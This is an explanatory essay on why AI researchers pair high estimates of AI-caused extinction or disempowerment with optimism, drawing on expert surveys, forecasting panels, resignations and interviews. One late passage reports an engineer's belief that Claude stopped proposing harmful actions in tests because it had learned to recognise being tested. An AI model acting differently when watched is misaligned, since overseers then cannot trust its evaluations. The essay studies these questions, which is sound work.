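# How experts combine high estimates of AI catastrophe with everyday optimism

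## The pattern and the charge of inconsistency

Many of the people who build and study artificial intelligence think it could end humanity, and when asked for a probability they often give 5%, 10% or more. Many of them also call themselves optimists, keep working in the field, and appear to live much as everyone else does. AI researchers had been exchanging such estimates for years before people began to argue publicly about this combination in September 2026.

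On September 8 of that year, Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic. He had spent three years there and at its rival OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from a very large body of text. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he accused both of racing toward AI that can improve itself. The post passed 100 million views within days. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares this with 6.1 million views for a nearly identical resignation post from OpenAI's Jan Leike in 2024, and about 1 million for Mrinank Sharma's departure from Anthropic in February 2026. Lichtenberg thinks Coxon's timing was good because the public had already turned against data centers, and adds that a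 warning can spread like this whether it is true or false.

People still working at Anthropic then agreed with him. Evan Hubinger leads the company's work on alignment science, which tries to make AI systems act in line with human goals. He replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that he also considers the risk from existing models low. The two judgments are consistent because the danger he has in mind comes from later systems that could build better versions of themselves. His estimate is not unusual either. Nolan cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher gave 5%, or 10% when the question specified losing control of AI.

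High estimates of AI catastrophe were routine within the field but news to people outside it. In *AISN #81*, the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe a surge of public attention, which grew further when the heads of the leading AI companies called for a slowdown. To convey how the warnings sounded to outsiders, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* compared them to Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing does not yet know how to make it safe. Most listeners would want to know why that person was still helping to build the plane.

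### What the percentages are about

A credence is a person's degree of confidence that something is true, expressed as a probability. Someone whose credence in extinction is 10% thinks it about as likely as drawing the one black ball from a bag of ten. A credence in extinction by AI is not a measured frequency, since there are no past cases to count. Jake Gold, an engineer, objects to the numbers for this reason. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026), he argues that when someone with Hubinger's title says "10%", the public hears an expert estimate, even though no field has a record of predicting such events.

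Some of the people who give these estimates acknowledge that they are intuitive. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers, as saying that anyone who gives such a probability is "just giving you their gut feeling". A gut feeling can still be a credence if the person really has it, whether or not it is a good one.

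These credences are informally called p(doom), the probability someone gives to AI causing an existential catastrophe. The term is ambiguous because people use "doom" in at least three senses.

Extinction means that every human dies, while permanent disempowerment means that people survive, perhaps in large numbers, but lose the ability to decide their own future for good. The largest surveys of researchers combine the two in questions about human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher who backed Coxon, wrote more loosely of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)". In response, Benthall (2026) asked in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)* what is similarly bad to extinction. The usual answer is disempowerment, though not everyone will accept that it is as bad as extinction.

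Some forecasting panels define a global catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. At that threshold, about 800 million people would die. This would be the worst event in recorded history, but it would be far short of extinction because more than seven billion people would survive.

These distinctions change estimates of how many lives a reduction in risk would save. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers says at the outset that he means only extinction by AI. He estimates that lowering its probability by 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million lives in expectation, based on a world population of a little over eight billion. For a global catastrophe at the 10% threshold, which would kill a tenth of that population, the same reduction would save about 800,000.

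Speakers also differ over dates and conditions. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability across the board, would kill everyone. On the book's website, in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, they quote estimates from several leaders of AI companies. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, quote two from Hinton. Set beside Hubinger's, they look like this:

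| Who | Number | Of what | By when | Quoted by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | above 10% | AI kills all humans | within the next decade | Maxwell |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% | AI wipes out humanity | in the next 20 years | Bensinger and colleagues |
| Geoffrey Hinton, April 2024 | more than 50% | "the existential threat" | no date | Bensinger and colleagues |
| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" | human extinction | within a year of roughly human-level AI | *Making Sense of the Death Race* |
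| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 10% to 25% | something goes "quite catastrophically wrong" for civilization | no date | *Making Sense of the Death Race* |

Hinton's two figures differ by a factor of five or more. He may have changed his mind or spoken loosely, but the figures don't necessarily contradict each other, because "the existential threat" can cover more than everyone dying and he gave no time limit for it. Legg's estimate covers only the period after human-level AI arrives. Amodei's outcome could include disasters that most of humanity survives. The percentages alone are not enough to rank the four men by how worried they are.

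The date attached to an estimate matters as much as the outcome. Suppose the danger were the same every year. A 10% chance within ten years would then mean a hazard rate (the chance per year that the thing happens, given that it has not happened yet) of about 1.05%. The rate would be about 0.53% for a 10% chance within twenty years, and about 0.14% for a 10% chance by 2100. So two people who both say "ten percent" can differ sevenfold on how dangerous an average year is. Nobody in this debate thinks the danger is actually constant, including Hubinger, who rates the danger from present models as low.

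People also change the dates when they repeat these estimates. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) correctly quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade", but a few lines later restates it as a greater than 10% chance "by 2030". Coxon had written "by the end of the decade" without giving a percentage. The restatement combines Hubinger's number with something like Coxon's date, which cuts the time allowed by more than half.

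Some of these estimates are also conditional. When Paul Christiano, formerly OpenAI's head of alignment, joined that company's board in the same week, he wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and that in that case "most people could die". Converting such an estimate into an overall forecast means multiplying it by the chance that the condition holds. Someone who sees a 50% chance of superintelligence arriving by some date, and a 20% chance of extinction if it does, puts the overall chance of extinction at 10%, leaving aside other routes to extinction. Bensinger and colleagues go much further than Christiano. They expect extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, but they also think governments can still prevent it.

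### The argument

With the terms in place, the charge against the experts runs as follows.

1. The percentages report what the experts believe.
2. Such beliefs conflict with optimism.
3. Someone who held them would live differently.
4. The experts live like other people.

So the experts are insincere, confused or irrational.

The charge of inconsistency combines two complaints. The first is about attitude. A person believes there is a serious chance of the worst thing that could happen, but is cheerful about the future anyway. This complaint rests on (1) and (2), and on the observation that many of these experts call themselves optimists. The second is about conduct and rests on (1), (3) and (4). A gloomy expert who carried on as normal would face only the complaint about conduct.

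The three verdicts also differ more than they seem to. A confused expert believes both the number and the hopeful outlook and has not noticed that they clash. An irrational expert sees how someone with that belief should act and fails to act that way. But an insincere expert never had the belief, which makes (1) false. Critics who settle on insincerity infer from the expert's cheerfulness and ordinary life that the expert never believed the percentage.

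The charge applies to individuals, too. If half the members of a profession were terrified and the other half serene, the profession would look inconsistent from a distance even if no member held inconsistent views. Premise (4) applies poorly to Coxon, who left. It applies better to Hubinger, who stayed and thinks Anthropic is "trying its best" but is not clearly on track to solve the problem.

### Two groups of accusers

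People who doubt the danger make the charge, and so do people who think the danger is worse than the experts admit.

Doubters most often charge that the fear is a sales pitch. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) summarizes the argument that a product that might destroy the world must be very powerful, which raises the company's valuation, and that frightened governments may write rules that only the biggest firms can afford to follow. Anthropic was weeks from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion, so the suspicion was predictable. Coxon anticipated it, writing "This is not a marketing stunt," and claimed that executives instead tone down in public the fear they express in private. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he also said that he had quit two months before any of his equity vested and so had nothing to gain from the company's share price. That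 answers the suspicion about him, but not about colleagues who still hold shares.

Cal Newport, a computer scientist, is a different kind of doubter. He does not believe that agents built on language models can become superintelligent by themselves. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he argues that the worry concerns one narrow class of system: agents with hacking tools and few safety checks that run for days without supervision. He says the companies could stop building these while losing almost no revenue, and he finds it deranged that they continue while warning of catastrophe. Unlike proponents of the marketing theory, Newport does not accuse them of insincerity. He guesses that they are irrational, in the grip of a quasi-religious ideology in which superintelligence will either heal the world or destroy it.

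Yudkowsky and Soares, by contrast, think the leaders' estimates are, if anything, too low, and they complain that the companies' actions are "remarkably out of step" with what their leaders say. They write that structural engineers generally aim to keep a bridge's chance of serious failure below 1 in 100,000 over fifty years. Amodei's estimate of 10% to 25% is at least ten thousand times that, for a disaster on the scale of civilization, and he presented the remaining 75% to 90% as the good news. A bridge engineer who estimated the same chance of a single death would expect the authorities to close the bridge.

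Yudkowsky and Soares consider several explanations. Engineers may get used to appalling risks, as they think anesthesiologists did for decades. Founders tend to overrate their own plans. An individual researcher may reason that the race will go on regardless, so quitting would save nobody and cost them a large salary. (Marks's account of why companies keep building also includes commercial pressure and the fear of less responsible rivals.) But Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that these explanations are incomplete, and that some leaders "don't really quite believe what they're saying". They borrow the economist Bryan Caplan's phrase "missing mood" to argue that someone who truly expected everyone they knew to die would show grief, horror or a desperate urge to prevent it. They find none of that in a founder who predicts the end of the world and adds that there will be great companies in the meantime.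 They acknowledge that this is a guess about other people's minds.

On sincerity, Yudkowsky and Soares end up close to the people who call the warnings marketing. Both infer from conduct that the belief in the danger is missing or shallow, but they draw different conclusions about AI. The doubters reason that if even the builders do not believe in the danger, nobody else has much reason to. Yudkowsky and Soares base their case on technical arguments about what superintelligence would do, and they see an executive's failure to feel the danger as one more reason for alarm. An expert's insincerity would be a reason to discount that expert's testimony, but it would not affect any other argument about the risk.

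The four premises need to be tested separately, because different evidence bears on each and one can be false while the others are true. Research on how people answer probability questions can help show whether a stated 10% reports a belief. Whether that belief rules out optimism depends on what the optimist is claiming. How the belief should change someone's life depends partly on how much they can do about the risk and how soon they expect it. How the experts actually live can be seen in their jobs, their money and their plans. If (1) is false, both complaints fail. If (2) is false, only the complaint about conduct remains, and if either (3) or (4) is false, only the complaint about attitude remains.

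## What surveys find about risk and optimism

To find out whether individual experts are both worried and hopeful, researchers have to ask the same people about both and compare each person's answers. They have done this in at least two surveys, one of AI authors in 2023 and one of language researchers in 2022. The organizers of the larger expert surveys of 2026 have released totals and medians for whole groups, which reveal much less about individuals.

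### The 2023 survey of AI authors

The larger of the two surveys is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports answers from 2,778 researchers surveyed in October 2023. All had published at one of six leading AI venues the year before.

One question asked respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist at some point. HLMI means unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then divided 100% among five possible outcomes for its overall long-run impact on humanity: "extremely good" (for instance, a rapid rise in human flourishing), "on balance good", roughly neutral, "on balance bad", and "extremely bad" (for instance, human extinction).

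The format suits this question because respondents could assign probabilities to both good and bad outcomes instead of choosing a side. Suppose a respondent assigns 15%, 35%, 25%, 15% and 10% to the five outcomes, from best to worst. Grace and colleagues would count this person as a net optimist because good outcomes get a higher total probability (50%) than bad ones (25%). The same person sees a 10% chance of something like extinction.

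In the survey, 68% of respondents thought AI more likely to turn out well than badly. Of these net optimists, 48% also put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more. So about 33% of all respondents, or close to 900 people, held both views.

Most of the surveyed authors with high risk estimates were also net optimists. Across the whole sample, 58% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, and 33% both gave such an estimate and were net optimists.

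Net optimists still tended to give lower estimates of risk. Among them, 48% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, compared with nearly 80% of other respondents. If optimism and risk estimates had been unrelated, about 39% of the sample would have been net optimists who gave such outcomes at least a 5% chance. The actual figure is 33%.

The published breakdown stops at the 5% threshold, while much of the public argument is about 10%. In the whole sample, 38% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance. Only about 25% gave at least 5% and were not net optimists, so no more than 25% can have given at least 10% and not been net optimists. That leaves at least 13% of the sample who were net optimists and gave at least 10%. The true share is between 13% and 33%, and anyone could calculate it from the public anonymized answers.

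Among net pessimists, who gave bad outcomes a higher total probability than good ones, 59% still gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance. Of all respondents, 64% put some probability on both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. The median probability for extremely bad outcomes was 5%, and the mean was higher, at 9%, because a minority gave very high estimates.

Grace and colleagues labeled respondents "net optimists" based on the probabilities they gave, without asking whether they felt optimistic. A respondent with 41% on good outcomes and 40% on bad ones would qualify. When the Generation Lab asked 216 computer science professors more directly in a 2023 poll, which Grace and colleagues cite, 72% described themselves as somewhat or extremely optimistic about where "we will land with AI in the end", and 17% as pessimistic. The 72% figure is close to the share of net optimists,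 which suggests that the label is roughly accurate for the group as a whole.

It is also unclear what respondents pictured as extremely bad. Katja Grace, who has led the survey since it began, says in the *FAQ* of AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group, that some respondents wrote in disasters other than extinction and that AI researchers often seem more concerned about those. As a check, each respondent also got one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median was 5% for two of the wordings and 10% for the third, which specified that humans fail to control advanced AI. Depending on the wording, between 41% and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%. The estimates were therefore no lower when the question named the catastrophe, although "extinction or disempowerment" still covers two very different outcomes.

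### Who gave these answers

The pattern holds across several groups of researchers. Those in universities and in industry both gave extremely bad outcomes a median probability of 5%, as did those who had studied in Asia and in North America. Industry researchers were slightly more hopeful, with a median of 30% for "on balance good" against 25% among academics. Seniority made little difference. Among researchers with more than 10,000 citations, 56% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, almost the same share as in the full sample. The share was somewhat lower, at 48%, among those with twenty or more years in their field.

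Most of these people were not specialists in AI risk. Only about 10% said they had given a great deal of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. AI Impacts found that the median estimate for extinction or disempowerment was also 5% among those who had given the subject little or very little thought. By the survey's examples, this means it had come up in conversation a few times at most. The finding counts against the suspicion that the headline figure came from worried activists answering in large numbers. But it also means that many of the 5% answers came from people who had hardly considered the question, and an estimate made on the spot may not reflect a firm belief.

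People who had thought a lot about the subject gave a higher median for extinction or disempowerment, at 9%. On the question with five outcomes, they also gave a higher median for extremely good outcomes, 15% against 10% among those who had thought less, while both groups' median for extremely bad outcomes was 5%. Grace and colleagues warn against reading much into such differences, since people may think about a topic because it already worries them. Still, if combining high risk estimates with optimism were a confusion that a little thought clears up, it should be less common among people who have thought a lot about the subject, and these medians give no sign that it is.

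Other answers in the same survey show that these researchers differed widely in outlook. When Grace and colleagues asked what rate of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity's future, 35% chose slower than the current speed, 39% chose faster and 27% chose no change. Seventy percent wanted society to give more priority to AI safety research, but 55% thought that people's concerns about future risks from AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. Grace and colleagues put that last question to only about a quarter of the sample, chosen at random. If that quarter was typical, at least 13% of the sample must have blamed misunderstanding for much of other people's worry while themselves giving extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, since 58% gave an estimate that high. They may have had different worries in mind when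 answering the two questions, or they may regard 5% as low compared with what they hear from others.

### Changes since 2016

Grace and colleagues had asked the same question in 2016 and 2022. The median respondent gave extremely good outcomes a 20% chance in 2016 and a 10% chance in both 2022 and 2023. The median for extremely bad outcomes was 5% all three times. So researchers became less hopeful mainly because they thought extremely good outcomes were less likely.

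The mean probability of extremely bad outcomes, however, fell from 14% to 9% in the last of these intervals, between 2022 and 2023, and the share of respondents giving at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. Yet respondents also came to expect HLMI sooner over those fourteen months, with the date by which they collectively saw a 50% chance of it moving from 2060 to 2047. Part of the change could be due to the sample, which grew from two venues to six, but in 2023 respondents from the original two venues answered much like everyone else.

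The 5% figure is somewhat less stable than it looks. Grace and colleagues also cite a 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, who put much the same question to 524 authors from two of the same conferences. The median was 2% for extremely bad outcomes and 20% for extremely good ones. Nobody has explained why the figure for extremely bad outcomes dipped in 2019 and then recovered. Small changes in sampling and wording could probably produce the difference between 2% and 5%, so it would be a mistake to treat either figure as precise.

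Another wave of the survey took place in 2024, but its results do not seem to have been published. The *FAQ*, which Grace wrote after the 2023 results appeared in a journal in October 2025, still describes the 2024 results as "coming soon". The latest published answers in this series are therefore more than three years old. There are signs that opinion has moved since then. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. In 2023, only 35% said that slower progress would make them most optimistic. The two questions are too different to measure a change in opinion, and people can want a slowdown while holding very different views about how things will turn out.

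### Language researchers in 2022

The other survey that matches up individual answers is older and smaller. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) polled specialists in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. Its main results come from 327 people surveyed in the months before ChatGPT's release.

In a survey by Michael and colleagues, 87% of respondents agreed that NLP research will have a positive net impact on the world in the future, and 36% agreed that decisions made by AI systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Some respondents held both views, with 23% agreeing with both statements.

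As in the survey of AI authors, the two attitudes pulled against each other without excluding each other. Among those who expected NLP to do good, 32% found a catastrophe plausible. Among those who did not, 60% did. (These figures imply an overlap of about 28%, not 23%. The likeliest reason for the difference is that the 23% is a share of all respondents, including those who declined to take a side on one of the statements.)

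Michael and colleagues suggest that respondents who agreed with both statements may think the potential benefits of AI outweigh a plausible threat to civilization. That is possible, but there are simpler explanations. The statement about catastrophe asks only whether it is plausible, so someone who puts the chance at 1% could reasonably agree. The statement about benefits also covers only one research field, while the one about catastrophe covers AI in general, so a respondent might expect translation software to do good and automated weapons to do harm. For these reasons, the 2022 result is weaker evidence than the 2023 one, where every respondent divided 100% between good and bad outcomes of the same technology.

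However, the wording probably kept some worried people out of the 36%. Several respondents objected that nuclear war was too high a threshold and said they would have agreed with a milder version. Agreement was also higher among women (46%) and members of underrepresented minorities (53%).

Unlike the other surveys, this one also asked respondents to guess how many of their colleagues would agree with each statement. Their guesses for the share who expected NLP to do good were more than 15 percentage points too low. Michael and colleagues take this as a sign that pessimists may be overrepresented in public discussion. If so, people are surprised by cheerful experts partly because they underestimate how cheerful experts are in general.

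### The forecasting panel of 2026

More recent evidence comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Every month, the Forecasting Research Institute uses it to survey AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, as well as members of the public and superforecasters, who have a proven record of accurate forecasts in tournaments. Three rounds in the spring and summer of 2026 covered AI's overall impact, its dangers and its benefits.

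The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports how panelists judged AI's effect on the United States over the next twenty years. In Wave 8, conducted in April and May, 57.5% of experts, 69.8% of superforecasters and 42.0% of the public expected the effect to be somewhat or very positive. Among experts, 72.7% thought that AI would make people better at solving problems, but 68.4% thought that it would make them worse at forming meaningful relationships.

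In Wave 9, in May and June, forecasters estimated the chance that AI causes a global catastrophe, again defined as more than a tenth of humanity dying within five years, under two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. In the rapid scenario, it can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks by then. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% in the slow scenario and 10% in the rapid one.

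For Wave 10, in June and July, forecasters considered the same range of speeds and estimated the benefits. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* has the results. Together, the median expert forecasts from the two rounds look like this:

| Forecast | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an AI-related global catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
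| Chance of an AI-related global catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| Chance of an AI-related global catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| US life expectancy in 2100 | 85 years | 95 years |

For comparison, the three diseases killed about 2.5 million people in 2023, and US life expectancy was 79. The median expert also expected rapid progress to lift economic growth in advanced economies to 5% a year in 2050, from a recent average of about 2%. Forecasters did not expect any of this to make people much more satisfied with their lives. On a scale from 0 to 10, the world average was 5.44 in 2025, and most median forecasts for 2040 were only 5.5 to 5.6, regardless of the speed of progress.

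In the table, experts expect the longest lives in the same scenario where they see the most danger. This makes the combination of risk and hope seem less strange, since the more powerful someone expects AI to be, the more reason they have to raise both estimates.

Superforecasters were the most optimistic of the three groups, followed by experts and then the public, and their estimates of harm fell in the same order. In Wave 9, forecasters also estimated the chance that AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by the end of 2050. The median was 70% for superforecasters, 62% for experts and 35% for the public. The public also expected AI to matter less. Superforecasters are not more alarmed about every risk, however, since in an earlier tournament they gave far lower estimates of extinction than AI experts did.

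These findings don't establish that the same people are worried and hopeful. The institute reports the share of experts who were positive in Wave 8 and the median estimate of catastrophe in Wave 9, but not how the positive experts answered the question about catastrophe. A median of 10% means that at least half of the experts gave 10% or more for the rapid world. Since 57.5% were positive, at least 7.5% of the panel must have been positive and also given 10% or more, if the same experts answered both rounds. The true overlap could be that small, or it could be half the panel or more.

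Even a large overlap between optimism and concern in the LEAP answers would be easier to explain than the overlap in the survey of AI authors, because the LEAP questions cover different places and periods. The question about good outcomes covers the United States until about 2046, while the one about risk covers the world until 2100. In the rapid-progress scenario, the median risk forecast doubles from 5% by 2050 to 10% by 2100, so an expert could expect two good decades followed by a dangerous half-century. The 10% also applies only if progress is rapid, and an expert who considers that unlikely would give a lower overall figure.

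### Specialists and company staff

Some of the highest estimates come from people who work on these dangers full time. In February 2026, the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small gathering of leaders in AI safety and related fields, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who let the organizers share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and nine people said 70% or more. The question did not mention AI, so the figures cover all causes.

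The group is heavily self-selected. People seldom devote a career to preventing an existential catastrophe unless they already think one fairly likely, and the organizers say the sample probably leans toward that view. Critics added that the guest list came largely from one intellectual circle and left out others that also worry about AI. The lowest answer anyone gave was 5%, which was the median answer among AI authors in 2023. These figures therefore describe the views of one community and can't be generalized to AI experts as a whole.

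The organizers did not ask about optimism, but a few written comments suggest that a high estimate need not mean a bleak outlook. One attendee put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they said might not make the future bad. A good part of that person's total therefore covered an outcome they did not necessarily consider bad.

Staff at AI companies are harder to survey. In the 2023 survey of AI authors, people from industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. The nearest thing to a count of their views is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement from July with 1,171 signatories from the companies that build the most advanced systems. The signatories include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. *Pacing the Frontier* begins with the hope that AI "could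 help create a dramatically better future". It then warns of "a real risk" that AI development speeds up beyond human ability to understand or control the results, and asks the US government to support work on ways of slowing it down.

Every signatory endorsed both halves, so in this case the same people hold both the hope and the fear. But they gave no probabilities, and the wording is mild enough that someone could agree with it whether they put the risk at 1% or 50%. Employees who felt only hope or only fear had less reason to sign.

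## How experts explain themselves in interviews

Interviewers sometimes ask experts how they live with both views, which surveys and signatures can't show. In *Living with a 50% P(AI Doom)*, a 2026 podcast conversation, Peter Clarke interviewed Shapira, a tech entrepreneur who runs the interview show *Doom Debates*. Clarke thought 50% was a reasonable estimate but objected that "nobody lives their life like that". The day before the interview, he had attended a five-hour AI summit in San Francisco with the president of OpenAI and Anthropic's head of product. By his estimate, the speakers spent one to five minutes on whether AI could harm humanity. Shapira replied that AI companies are led by people who already think leading them is moral, so their conferences are a poor place to look for alarm.

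People who face this question say that the odds still favor a good outcome, that the number is only a guess, that nothing they do in private would change it, that the technology is coming anyway, that its benefits are worth the risk, that the danger doesn't feel real, or that working on the problem keeps them going. Most give more than one of these answers. The estimates they are explaining differ a good deal:

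| Speaker | When | Estimate | Outcome | Time span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | September 2026 | 10% is not unreasonable | AI kills all humans | ten years |
| Liron Shapira | 2026 | 50% | humanity permanently loses more than 99% of the value its future could have had | by 2050 |
| Carl Feynman, AI engineer | 2025 | 43% | humanity dies out within about a generation | no date |
| Anonymous researcher at a major AI lab | by mid-2024 | 25% | human extinction | by 2100 |
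| The same researcher | by mid-2024 | 85% | permanent human disempowerment | by 2100 |
| Paul Christiano | November 2026 | "high risk", no figure | AI takeover | three years |

### Who agrees to explain

People who give long interviews about doom are not representative of AI researchers. Feynman, son of the physicist Richard Feynman, has worked in AI engineering for 45 years and rarely talks to the media. He told Shapira that he came on *Doom Debates* because he agrees with its mission of warning the public of imminent extinction.

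Company heads have other reasons to be careful. For his 2026 documentary *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, Daniel Roher interviewed a few dozen experts, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Ostrovsky (2026), in *'I Have This Baby on the Way. Are We Doomed?'*, found that the three executives mostly recited talking points. Roher did not expect much else from Altman, who was not going to be "derailed by saying something stupid to some schmuck". The executives' explanations are therefore weak evidence of what they privately think.

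The journalist Jasmine Sun gets around this by interviewing researchers at the leading labs off the record, usually for about an hour, as she told the podcast host Qureshi in June 2026. Her sources can speak more freely than Altman can, but nobody else can check what they said or match it to a probability. Sun also said that "doomer" has become a low-status label in Silicon Valley for someone timid and hostile to progress, so worried researchers, and not only chief executives, have a reason to sound more cheerful than they feel.

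Any explanation can be an excuse that the speaker thought of later. Feynman concluded in about 2003 that AI might end in doom, but kept working in AI for some twenty years. He says he thought the danger was a long way off, and his later conduct supports this. When Microsoft released its Bing chatbot and it behaved in ways he found malicious, he decided the danger was no longer remote and asked his employer to keep him off AI projects, whereas someone who had only been making excuses could have found a new one and carried on.

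### Good odds and rough guesses

Feynman's estimate of 43% leaves a 57% chance of other outcomes, and when Shapira called him an optimist, he agreed that he probably was one by the standards of the show. Most well-known estimates are lower. Elon Musk's is around 20%, according to Axios. Experts with much higher estimates can't explain their optimism this way. The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has given a figure of 99.99%, and the anonymous researcher in the table sees at most a 15% chance that humanity avoids permanent disempowerment this century.

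Experts differ in what they imagine happening in the good cases. Feynman's best case is a superintelligence, available in millions of copies, that fixes everything forever. But he admits that he doesn't know what happens in most of the good cases, which he puts at 57%, and expects that "somebody smarter than me will do the right thing". In most of Shapira's good half, people become frightened enough to pause AI, or the problem turns out to be easier than he thinks. If someone does build superintelligence, he puts the chance of a good outcome at 25% or less.

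If things go well in every case where nobody builds superintelligence by 2050, and in 25% of the cases where somebody does, Shapira must put the chance that nobody builds it at about one in three to get 50% overall. Humanity then holds back in two thirds of his good outcomes, so he is much more optimistic about human restraint than about AI. His overall estimate of a good outcome would fall toward 25% if he came to think that a pause was impossible.

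Hinton states most clearly that the numbers are guesses. He has put the chance at 10% to 20% while calling such figures gut feelings, and he repeated the point on the BBC's *Newsnight* on September 9, 2026, the day after Coxon's resignation. 凤凰网's *AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近* (2026), a Chinese report on the interview, quotes him as saying that 10% within ten years seems reasonable but that nobody knows how to calculate such a figure. He gives the reason that people have never dealt with a technology that may soon be smarter than they are.

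He still thinks some estimates are better than others, and in the same interview he called an estimate of 1% silly. He also said he used to think the danger was 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now thinks it may be ten or less. His earlier estimate of 10% covered twenty years, so if his figure now covers ten, he thinks the average year is about twice as dangerous. Calling the figure a guess explains why he won't defend its exact value, but it can't explain his calm, because he clearly takes the guess seriously.

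In a comment on the interview, Feynman explained how he arrived at a number as exact as 43%. He began with 50% "based on feels" and then moved it by a few points whenever the news made him more or less worried. It was once in the 70s and has since come down to 41%. He raised it after Anthropic's Claude, which had proposed harmful actions more and more often over several versions, suddenly stopped proposing them in tests. He took this to mean that the model had become smart enough to recognize a test, as he had predicted in about 2002. He lowered it when prominent people signed a statement against building superintelligence. He finds these adjustments easier to defend than the starting point, and the difference between 41% and 43% means little.

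Shapira's 50% is an even looser estimate. He has no objection to double-digit estimates, including the 12% he recalls from Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. He does object to figures such as 0.01%, and he says 50% partly to make clear how much he disagrees with the people who give them.

An anonymous associate professor of computer science who works on a major lab's alignment team gives the fullest account of holding a high estimate of AI catastrophe on evidence they admit is poor. In AI Impacts' *Interview on the strength of the evidence for AI risk claims*, they concede that the evidence is weaker and more speculative than governments usually want before adopting expensive policies, and that a person who accepts such arguments might also have to believe "lots of other people saying crazy sounding things".

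These experts still consider the risk of AI catastrophe high, for three reasons. For most of their lives, things they thought likely have tended to happen about as often as they expected. Accomplished people share their view, and attempts to refute it have been poor. The last reason is the strongest, since anyone can examine the refutations. A good record on ordinary questions may not carry over to extinction, and the accomplished people may also hold the view because others like them do.

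### Children and private plans

Shapira told Feynman that he has to "live for the good 50%". He has young children and is often asked why, given what he believes. He reasons that nobody can finish raising children early, because they take decades to grow up. Having them makes sense only on the assumption that the world continues, and he thinks it may well continue, so he believes people should have children when they would have had them anyway. He is more willing to spend now on pleasures that don't depend on a long future, though he still saves for old age.

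His own dates complicate this. He puts the chance of losing control, with everyone dead or nearly all future value gone, at 40% by the early 2030s, which leaves ten percentage points for the rest of the period to 2050. If humanity reaches the early 2030s safely, the remaining risk up to 2050 is about one in six. Most of the risk he sees therefore falls while his children are still young, and a prospective parent could learn a great deal by waiting a few years. He does not consider this, though people whose time for having children is short might not be able to wait.

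He also rejects the idea that a consistent doomer would turn to violence. He says that killing the head of an AI company would not change anyone's policy on AI, and that a change that binds all of humanity has to come through democracy. He told Clarke that he was open to suggestions, but on this view someone can think the danger is enormous and still find almost nothing unusual to do about it in private.

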